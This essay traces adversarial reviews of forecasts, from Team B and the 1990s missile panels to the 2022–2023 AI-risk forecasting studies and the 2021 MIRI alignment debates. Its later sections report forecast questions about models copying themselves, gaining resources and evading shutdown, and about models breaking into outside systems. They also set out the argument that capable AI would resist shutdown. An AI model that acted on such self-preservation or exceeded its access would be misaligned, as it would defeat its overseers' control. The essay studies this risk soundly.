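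The panel first met on 25 August and had about two months before the two sides exchanged drafts. The board and Bush had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort criticising estimates going back to the early 1960s. The CIA asked the panel to avoid "recriminations" about the past, but Pipes and his colleagues refused. They reasoned that the panel would soon dissolve, and that one better estimate would do little good if the CIA went back to its old methods. In their final report, Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues admitted that they had too little time and that their work had flaws.

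Team B mainly accused the CIA's analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as you would in their place. Most American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring an attack. The panel said the analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders agreed, but that those leaders actually believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. In excerpts republished by the National Institute for Public Policy, the panel said the analysts had relied on "hard" data collected by technical means and neglected "soft" evidence about how Soviet strategists thought. It also warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

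The two sides met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. The CIA sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals, professors and senior officials. Howard Stoertz, the head of Team A, sat at the back. Pipes recalls that the CIA's main speaker had hardly begun when a question from a member of Team B left the analyst silent and open-mouthed. Stoertz eventually stepped in, but by most accounts Team A lost badly. A debate like this could show which side argued better under pressure, but it was a poor way to learn what Soviet leaders believed.

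### What the Senate committee found

The Senate committee reviewed how the exercise had worked but declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and wanted more of it. It found that the two sides had listened to each other on the technical questions and that the B Teams had clearly helped there. On Soviet objectives, there was little discussion between the two sides about the broader issues.

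The committee blamed this mainly on the choice of panel members, who came from "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". It believed this choice had decided the result in advance. It also criticised the agencies for sending junior specialists to face famous opponents, and said that nobody had supervised the panel's objectives closely enough. The exercise had portrayed the agencies as doves, although their staff held a wide range of views.

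Leaks did further damage. The Boston Globe reported on the panel in October, while the panel was still working, and The New York Times put the story on its front page on 26 December. The committee could not establish who had talked to the press. It said the published versions were garbled and one-sided, and rejected a claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees".

The committee's explanation is plausible, but the panel on objectives had a different kind of question from the technical panels, as well as different members. More measurements can settle how accurately a missile lands, but not what a foreign leader would do in a crisis. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* reports that Paul Warnke, who ran arms-control policy early in Carter's presidency, thought both problems had doomed the panel. He argued that independent analysis of objectives was impractical and that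 everyone on the panel had made a career of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm.

A one-sided panel would have been a problem even with an easier question. The earlier rule for averaging two estimates extends to larger groups. If $n$ people make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of each pair have correlation $\rho$, the expected squared error of their average, relative to that of one person, is

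$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

Consulting ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 cuts the expected squared error by only 18% compared with consulting one. Consulting three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 cuts it by 53%. These correlations are invented, and the calculation assumes that the group as a whole leans neither way. Ten people who all lean towards alarm would do worse than it suggests.

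Gary Hart, one of three senators who added their own views, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies already had the right to dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought the panel had intimidated people with more balanced opinions rather than encouraged dissent.

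Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of panel members. He argued that the panel was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had doubted them. He said a similar panel in the early 1960s, after the agencies had exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, should have consisted of people who had doubted this "missile gap". He added that officials would call any panel biased if they disliked its findings, and that the fair test was whose account best predicted and explained events. Malcolm Wallop thought the committee had avoided the main question, because nobody could judge the quality of two opposing estimates without asking which was more accurate.

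Moynihan's argument is good when people know which way an organisation's estimates err, as they did for the missile forecasts of the 1960s. But if the estimates have since become too high, a panel chosen to look for underestimates is unlikely to notice.

Pipes also questioned the committee's neutrality. A staff member who had recently retired from the CIA, and who later returned to it, wrote most of the committee's report. The first draft included an accusation that Team B had colluded with the advisory board. After three members of Team B read the draft and objected, the committee removed the personal accusations before publishing the report.

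### What later evidence showed

Team B made the stronger argument about the 1960s, but most of its forecasts were wrong. It said the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles, which the Soviet Union never fielded. It criticised the draft estimate for predicting that the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, would remain a small programme, but the Soviet Union deployed none. The panel found no evidence of a new Soviet way to detect submarines and treated that absence as ominous, but no such threat appeared.

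Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped negotiate the arms treaties that Pipes and Nitze distrusted, and the CIA published his review. But readers can check his conclusions about bombers and missiles against counts that don't depend on his politics.

By then the official estimates were also too high. Every yearly estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. The agencies believed Soviet military spending was growing by 4% to 5% a year, but in 1982 CIA analysts found that it had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. Team B had seen no sign that economic limits were restraining the build-up. Its members were right about a fault in older estimates, but the agencies had already begun to make the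 opposite mistake, and Team B's advice would have made that mistake worse.

Soviet intentions are less certain. Garthoff says no evidence has emerged that Soviet leaders ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war, though he accepts that the question can't be fully settled. In 1986 Pipes still thought they believed it. Soviet military writers had largely stopped boasting about victory, but Pipes attributed this to the publicity around Team B, which had shown them how bad such talk looked abroad. On that view, both boasts and silence would count as evidence for his theory.

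Team B still has defenders. In a 2025 introduction to the excerpts, the National Institute for Public Policy credits it with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat, and says that analysts still make some of the errors it identified. Its warning about mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks as you do, was sound. Garthoff himself finds examples, such as the analysts' failure to see why Soviet planners wanted so many medium-range weapons for a war in Europe and Asia. But analysts can recognize this mistake and still not know what the opponent thinks.

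### Did Team B change the estimate?

Pipes was sure it did. He wrote that the draft he saw in late October differed little from earlier estimates, but that on 2 December Team A presented a version that agreed with Team B on every essential point. He suspected that Bush had ordered the revision. Stoertz, who had led Team A, replied in a letter that the agencies had grown more worried year by year, mainly because the Soviet Union kept strengthening its forces despite an arms agreement. He said they had adopted some valid points from the B Teams but not the panels' more extreme views. Pipes answered that readers would see who was right when they could compare the October draft with the final text.

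The wording of estimates from other years supports much of Stoertz's account. In 1974 the CIA's drafters doubted that Soviet leaders had decided whether to accept equality with the United States or seek clear superiority. The military services dissented, saying that Soviet leaders expected the balance to shift decisively in their favour and give them more freedom to act abroad. By 1976 the main text said Soviet leaders hoped their forces would give them "more latitude" abroad, which was close to the services' position two years earlier. Team B conceded in its own report that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years, so the agencies had been moving towards its view before it existed. That trend doesn't rule out the possibility that Team B moved the estimate further in November.

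Garthoff examined declassified records and found that Team B had little direct effect on the estimates. It made some CIA statements about Soviet objectives more cautious and equivocal, and it encouraged the military services to write stronger dissents. Later estimates did adopt some of its views on particular weapons, but he says this was because of new evidence. By early 1980 the main text again described the two sides as roughly equal. Team B most clearly reached the second of the four levels of effect, a change in the argument.

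Team B may have had more influence outside the agencies. Members of the panel helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending, and Pipes says nearly thirty of that committee's members were among President Reagan's early appointments. The leaks that the Senate committee deplored also brought Team B's views to a large audience. But Pipes admits that the panel mostly voiced doubts that were already spreading, so Reagan might have adopted the same policies without it.

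After the Team B exercise, the CIA consulted outsiders more often, though as advisers rather than rivals, and chose people with a wider range of views. Stoertz wrote that analysts paid more attention to Soviet military doctrine in later estimates, and he gave the B Teams some of the credit. Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, and according to Pulcini, the Senate's study prevented anyone from repeating the exercise.

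### Two panels on one missile estimate

In November 1995 the agencies issued NIE 95-19, *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (CIA, 1995). Its main judgement was that no country apart from the major declared nuclear powers would develop or acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states by 2010. North Korea was working on a missile that might reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands, but it was unlikely to build one with a longer range. The estimate called foreign assistance "a wild card" that could speed up a country's programme.

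The estimate was very controversial politically. At a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on it a year later, the opening statement noted that some in the Clinton administration had used it as a reason to defer a missile defence system. Republicans suspected that the analysts had written what the administration wanted. Congress's auditors made a narrower criticism in *Foreign Missile Threats* (GAO, 1996), which was that the agencies had expressed their main judgement with complete certainty despite gaps in their intelligence.

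Congress ordered an independent review, and the CIA's director asked Robert Gates, a former director, to lead it. The seven members included Sidney Drell, a physicist, and Jasper Welch, a retired general who had served on Team B. In their unanimous report, *NIE 95-19* (CIA, 1996), they found no sign that politics had influenced the analysts, but they found that managers had neglected an obviously sensitive estimate, which made it "politically naive". The agencies had worked on the estimate slowly for months and then rushed to finish it. The panel called leaving Alaska and Hawaii out of the main judgement "foolish from every possible perspective".

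The panel also thought that the analysts could have made a stronger case for their conclusion. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and no country had ever built a multistage long-range missile without testing it. A flight test would give the United States warning, since test programmes usually lasted several years. Two internal reviewers had warned in the autumn of 1995 that the analysis was too thin, but the analysts had made only superficial changes.

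But the panel also found serious gaps. The analysts had hardly considered why a country might want such missiles, which matters because a weapon meant to threaten a city needs much less accuracy than one meant to hit a military base. They had also paid too little attention to missiles launched from ships and to the possibility that Russia or China might one day sell a long-range missile. The panel recommended a standing "Red Team" of inventive technical people who would look for routes to a missile that the agencies had not expected. Even so, it agreed that developing countries were unlikely to build their own ICBMs before 2010, and judged the case for this to be even stronger than the estimate had made it.

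Congress also set up a second panel, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, led by the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* that Republicans created the commission because the 1995 estimate had undercut their case for missile defence, and that they were repeating Team B. Wolfowitz did serve on both panels, but congressional leaders of both parties nominated the commission's nine members. The commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) lists among them Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of missile defence, and Lee Butler, a retired general who had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons.

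In July 1998 all nine members of the commission agreed that the missile threat from North Korea, Iran and Iraq was growing. They concluded that these countries could acquire the means to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to, or ten in Iraq's case, and that American officials might not know about the decision for several of those years. The Lexington Institute, a defence think tank that praises the commission's work, quotes these findings. Garwin's agreement means more than Pipes's agreement with Nitze, because Garwin had little reason to want the result.

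Gates and Rumsfeld answered different questions, though their conclusions seem to conflict. Gates's panel asked whether a hostile country was likely to build and test an ICBM by 2010, while Rumsfeld's commission asked how soon a country with foreign help could have one if it decided to build it. An AI developer and a critic may likewise disagree, even if they accept the same evidence, when the developer asks whether a model will probably help someone build a weapon and the critic asks whether it could.

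One real disagreement was over testing. Gates's panel could not imagine a country putting a nuclear warhead on an untested missile, so it expected years of warning. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* argues that countries which copy proven designs need few tests. In April 1999, for example, Pakistan answered an Indian missile test within days by testing two missiles based on Chinese and North Korean technology.

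### North Korea's launch and the 1999 estimate

On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to put a satellite into orbit. The rocket had a third stage that American analysts had not known about, which was strong evidence that a poor country could make progress on long-range rockets without the United States noticing.

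In September 1999 the agencies published a summary of their new estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*. They ranked Russia, China and North Korea as the countries most likely to threaten the United States with ICBMs by 2015, followed by Iran as a probable threat and Iraq as a possible one. *NK, Iran, and Iraq Pose Threat By 2010* (Mannion, 1999) reports that the agencies thought North Korea, Iran and Iraq could each test an ICBM capable of hitting the United States by the end of the next decade. In 1995 the agencies had said that no hostile country except North Korea had the technical ability to develop an ICBM within 15 years.

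The agencies had also changed their method. They hired missile contractors to work out what sort of ICBM a hostile state might build, and consulted political and economic experts about the conditions in which a country might sell one. The agencies assessed threats to the whole United States rather than to the contiguous 48 states and Canada. They also expected new missile powers to test less than the United States and the Soviet Union had, so they dated a threat from the first successful flight test instead of from deployment. That change alone would make the estimated date of a threat years earlier, even if the missile's development had not sped up.

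The agencies said they had taken the Rumsfeld commission's recommendations into account, but they also had other reasons to change their minds. In its February 2000 testimony, *Statement for the Record*, the CIA cited the North Korean launch as a sign of growing missile capabilities. Iran tested a new medium-range missile six days after the commission reported. And Gates's panel had already asked the agencies to cover Alaska and Hawaii, consider missile sales, and have technical experts imagine unexpected designs, so the commission doesn't deserve sole credit for the new methods.

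The agencies would probably have become more worried about North Korea after its launch even if the commission had never met. Iraq is a slightly better test of the critics' influence. It was under international sanctions and had made no comparable launch, yet the agencies went from judging it unable to build an ICBM to judging it a possible threat. This change is more likely to have come from the new way of asking the question, and so from the outside critics, though part of it may simply reflect the move of the end date from 2010 to 2015.

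In July 1999, two months before the intelligence agencies published their new estimate, President Clinton signed a law that made it national policy to deploy a missile defence system as soon as the technology allowed. The commission may have helped persuade members of Congress to pass it, but they had also seen the North Korean launch.

### How the forecasts turned out

The 1995 estimate's main judgement held. By the end of 2010, no country outside the declared nuclear powers had successfully tested a missile that could reach the contiguous states. North Korea's larger rocket, the Taepo Dong-2, failed less than a minute into its first flight, in 2006. This doesn't show that the agencies were right to be certain, because North Korea paused its long-range missile tests from 1999 to 2006, during and after talks with the United States, and might have got further if it had continued.

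The 1999 estimate was less accurate. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in 2012 but did not flight-test an ICBM until July 2017, two years after the forecast period ended. That part of the forecast would be right if the 2012 rocket counted as a threat. Iran, rated a "probable" threat, had not tested an ICBM by 2015. American forces found no ICBMs in Iraq after invading in 2003. A single wrong "probably" is weak evidence of poor judgement, but the errors about the new missile powers all overstated the threat.

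The Lexington Institute says the Rumsfeld commission's findings "have stood the test of time remarkably well", and points to a leaked intelligence assessment that North Korea could fit a nuclear weapon on a long-range missile. But 19 years passed between the commission's report and North Korea's first ICBM test. The commission had estimated five years, counted from North Korea's decision to build such a missile, and nobody outside the country's leadership knows when it made that decision. Supporters can say the decision came late, and critics can say five years was too short, but neither side can prove its case.

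## Forecasters and AI experts argue over extinction risk, 2022 to 2025

The disputes over Soviet and North Korean missiles dragged on partly because the two sides never agreed in advance on what would prove either of them wrong. Adversarial collaboration is meant to fix this. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, uses the term to mean that opposing scientists design decisive tests together.

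The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of hostile papers, and used it himself. He had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth's data showed no such limit. They reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and found that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest people. Nobody has data on human extinction, so researchers who tried the method on AI risk had to use forecasts.

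### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

The participants went through four stages of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In principle, this rewards people for persuading others of the truth rather than just persuading them, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward anyone for it.

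Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other causes of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, which made their disagreement about extinction harder to explain.

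Critics blamed the tournament for the continued disagreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that discussion within teams had dwindled. If they were right, more time and better opponents should have brought the two sides closer.

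### A second attempt

FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

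The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both sides argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for AI, and most attended sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

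After all this, the median sceptic had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%.

Even the drop to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had come out just before the project began. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

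In percentage points, the concerned group moved a fifth of the way towards the sceptics, who hardly moved. In log-odds, the concerned group moved about 5% of the way and the sceptics about 3%. Even if the debate caused all of this movement, both log-odds figures are far below the 37% weight of advice (the share of the distance people move towards another's view) typical of laboratory experiments.

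### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and spent about an hour on each of four others. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

A question that would completely change someone's mind is not much use if they are almost certain of the answer already. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ranked the questions by "value of information", which takes account of both how far an answer would move someone and how likely they think that answer is. It starts from a standard measure of uncertainty. If someone gives catastrophe a probability $p$, their uncertainty is

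$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero when they are certain either way and highest at 50%. If they think the answer to the crux will be yes with probability $c$, and would then move to $p_{\text{yes}}$ or $p_{\text{no}}$, the value of the crux is the uncertainty they expect to lose:

$$H(p) - \left[c\,H(p_{\text{yes}}) + (1-c)\,H(p_{\text{no}})\right].$$

One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". A concerned participant with the alias Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of such a finding at 31.5%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if it happened. The organisers then worked out that Yael would have to go down to 19.4% if it didn't, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances,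 must average out to the present one:

$$0.315 \times 30.5\% + 0.685 \times 19.4\% \approx 22.9\%.$$

Yael's uncertainty is 0.538 now. It would be 0.615 after a yes and 0.492 after a no, for a weighted average of 0.531. Learning the answer would remove only about 1.4% of Yael's uncertainty, which is typical of the concerned group on this question.

A second measure shows whether a crux would bring two people together. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20%, which is 22.7 percentage points below Yael. Blake would hardly move either way, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points if METR found the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't. Blake thought a finding 15% likely. Combining that with Yael's 31.5% gives about 22%, and the expected gap is

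$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6.$$

So they would expect to end up about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%. No other crux in the study would bring typical pairs closer together than this one, which would work mainly by reassuring Yael if nothing happened.

The small numbers don't prove that the sceptics were closed-minded, because a confident person should expect most new evidence to change their estimate little. For example, someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, since that alone would make their present estimate higher than 0.1%.

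### What would change their minds

The table gives each group's median answers to six of the questions. The last two columns show each group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe if the answer were yes.

| Question (by 2030) | Chance of yes, sceptics | Chance of yes, concerned | Risk if yes, sceptics | Risk if yes, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
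| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive model after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.20% | 30% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

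Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if superforecasters did. The concerned group would cut their estimate to 6% if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, became less worried. But the median sceptic's estimate would not change at all if those researchers changed their minds. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, saw little reason to follow them and wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me."

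If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. Participants probably meant this, rather than that they would copy their friends. It is still a problem for an organisation that hopes to correct itself by hiring critics, because if its staff think the critics reason badly, they will learn nothing even when a critic changes their mind.

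Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median person on either side would not have changed their estimate of the risk at all on learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the government required tests of AI systems before release.

### Why they stayed apart

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the stalemate. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did. The one exception was that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed this out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

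That omission is close to the centre of the dispute, because the two sides started from opposite defaults. The sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events. If it takes five steps, each with a one in four chance, the risk is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%. The concerned group thought the same of survival. If survival takes three safeguards, each with a 91% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.91^3$, or about 25%. These examples are invented, but they show how careful people can reach either group's starting estimate with the same kind of arithmetic. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

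The two groups also differed in how much they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, and noted that elaborate predictions about technology usually fail. One reader of the summary suggested that the concerned group might not especially favour such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. A second reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and thought that an argument probably isn't good enough if it doesn't persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record. That is a reasonable point against the concerned group's confidence, though the record is mostly for events less than two years away.

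Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected machines to remain clumsy in the physical world and some important tasks to still require people.

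When the organisers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being, the two groups' estimates were much closer. The concerned group put the total probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group placed 35 of its 40 percentage points before 2100, while the sceptics placed only about 8 of their 30 there and 20 after 2200. This agreement is therefore of little help to a lab deciding whether to release a model this year, because the sceptics expect most of the risk to come from much later systems.

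### Who was in the room

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, which limits what the result can show. The sceptics had already been through one tournament designed to persuade them and still put the risk below 1%, so the group probably excluded anyone the arguments could easily persuade. Randomly chosen forecasters and experts might have changed their estimates more. But a lab that brings in a well-known critic also chooses someone who has heard its case and rejected it, so the selected group may be more realistic than a random sample.

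Several sceptics thought the labels exaggerated the dispute. Blake wrote, "I consider that I'm risk concerned", and Gus said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die than to a 25% chance. People who think this way could agree with the concerned group about what to do without accepting its estimate of the risk.

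The study provides much less evidence about beliefs inside AI labs. The participants were anonymous, and it is unclear how many, if any, worked at one. The description of how FRI recruited the concerned group names two research organisations, Rethink Priorities and Epoch, but no lab. The 2022 tournament included AI researchers from industry but did not set lab staff against outsiders. Nobody in either project had to delay a product after changing their mind, and nobody had seen a rival's confidential test results. The debaters had mostly public information, so their failure to converge doesn't show whether a lab and a reviewer who share confidential evidence would come closer to agreement.

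### The first forecasts come due

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
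|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The Olympiad result came five years before the experts' median predicted date and ten years before the superforecasters'.

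There is little evidence that the experts were also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as those who did badly. A simple rule that extended existing trends was more accurate than the typical individual from either group.

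The AI results undermine one of the sceptics' arguments, that progress takes longer than enthusiasts expect. But they provide little evidence about whether powerful AI would want to kill anyone or be able to, and the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century.

### Have the cruxes been settled?

Most of the 2023 cruxes run until 2030, but at least one seems to have been settled. The question was whether AI would find the key pieces of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. Claude's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts because the hypothesis is both a Millennium Prize problem and on Hilbert's list.

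The sceptics had thought this achievement, one of AI's most impressive, more likely than the concerned group had. Neither group expected it to change their estimates much, so it should leave their dispute almost unchanged. By their own forecasts, the median sceptic should now put the risk of extinction at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant should put it at 20%, slightly lower than if the achievement hadn't happened.

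The question about METR is harder to settle. Models did break into outside systems in the summer of 2026, but a positive answer requires a conclusion that models can do all three things, including evading shutdown. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that one criterion was much harder than the rest for models that run on specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. The break-ins come closer to satisfying the question about disabling a model, because its list of power-seeking behaviour includes autonomous hacking. But that question also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the model, and people could argue over whether a temporary suspension counts.

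Even clear answers might not change people's estimates as they predicted. The concerned group had expected new AI policies to matter little to their estimates, yet three of them became less worried during the project because of the political response to AI. Another question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of existential risk after such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour, perhaps because some of them now expected the disasters to frighten governments into acting. If an hour's thought can reverse the direction of an update, a lab's promise that a certain test result would change its mind also deserves some suspicion.

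### Rivals who agreed about the near future

A later attempt to find cruxes failed in a different way. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The same month, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written in their newsletter of the same name that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

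In July a few people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then drafted a joint statement, which both sets of authors revised until they could sign it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, they agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that independent auditors should regularly check frontier models, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous. They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029.

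The statement clarified the published argument but did not address the long-term dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. Since April, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed had moved their median dates for human-level AI two to four years later, to 2030, 2033 and 2035. They attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, which does not establish whether critics had prompted any of the improvements.

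Opponents can agree and still be wrong, even though their biases ought to cancel out. The signatories agreed that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently. About a year after they published the statement, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician was involved, so the forecast may still turn out to be correct because it specified "independently", but it already looks too cautious. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 had made the same kind of mistake. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve, but nearly all of them guessed too low.

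## Lab researchers answer outside critics of alignment, 2021 to 2026

Some lab researchers were arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, months before the first of those forecasting projects began. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for about two decades. By September 2021, according to MIRI, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him because he thought the field had made almost no progress.

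In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky and his colleagues debated alignment in chatrooms with researchers from other organisations, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The participants included Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo, who had joined OpenAI by the time the logs came out, and Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI that year and ran a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. None of them ran an AI lab, so the logs can show whether Yudkowsky persuaded other professional AI safety researchers, but not whether he could have persuaded a lab executive.

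### Could a harmless AI help with alignment?

Much of the disagreement was about whether AI systems could do useful alignment research while they were still too weak to be dangerous. If they could, a lab might reasonably keep building better models and use each one to help make the next one safe. Otherwise, the help would come too late, because only systems strong enough to be dangerous could provide it.

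*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) goes over this dispute line by line, starting from Shah's summary of Yudkowsky's case. According to that summary, developers will keep improving AI until it can destroy the world, and someone will then destroy it by accident unless someone else first uses AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to end the danger. Plans that powerful have to come from a system that predicts consequences, looks for obstacles and finds ways around them, which Yudkowsky calls consequentialist reasoning. On this view, training selects systems for what they can achieve without controlling what they aim at, and almost any aim is easier to reach if the system survives and gains power.

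Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compared such a plan to a laser that must hit a distant target through fog and mirrors. To succeed, the plan has to correct for whatever gets in its way, including people who try to shut the system down. Its designers therefore need a plan that overcomes every kind of interference except interference from those people.

Ngo replied that people might not need a system like that, because a more limited AI could do alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world, and people could then act on the results. Yudkowsky called this "just not plausible". In his view, AI systems that do better alignment research than people are "dangerous in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", however they do it. He compared asking for a system weak enough to be safe but able to perform a world-saving task to asking for "nonwet water".

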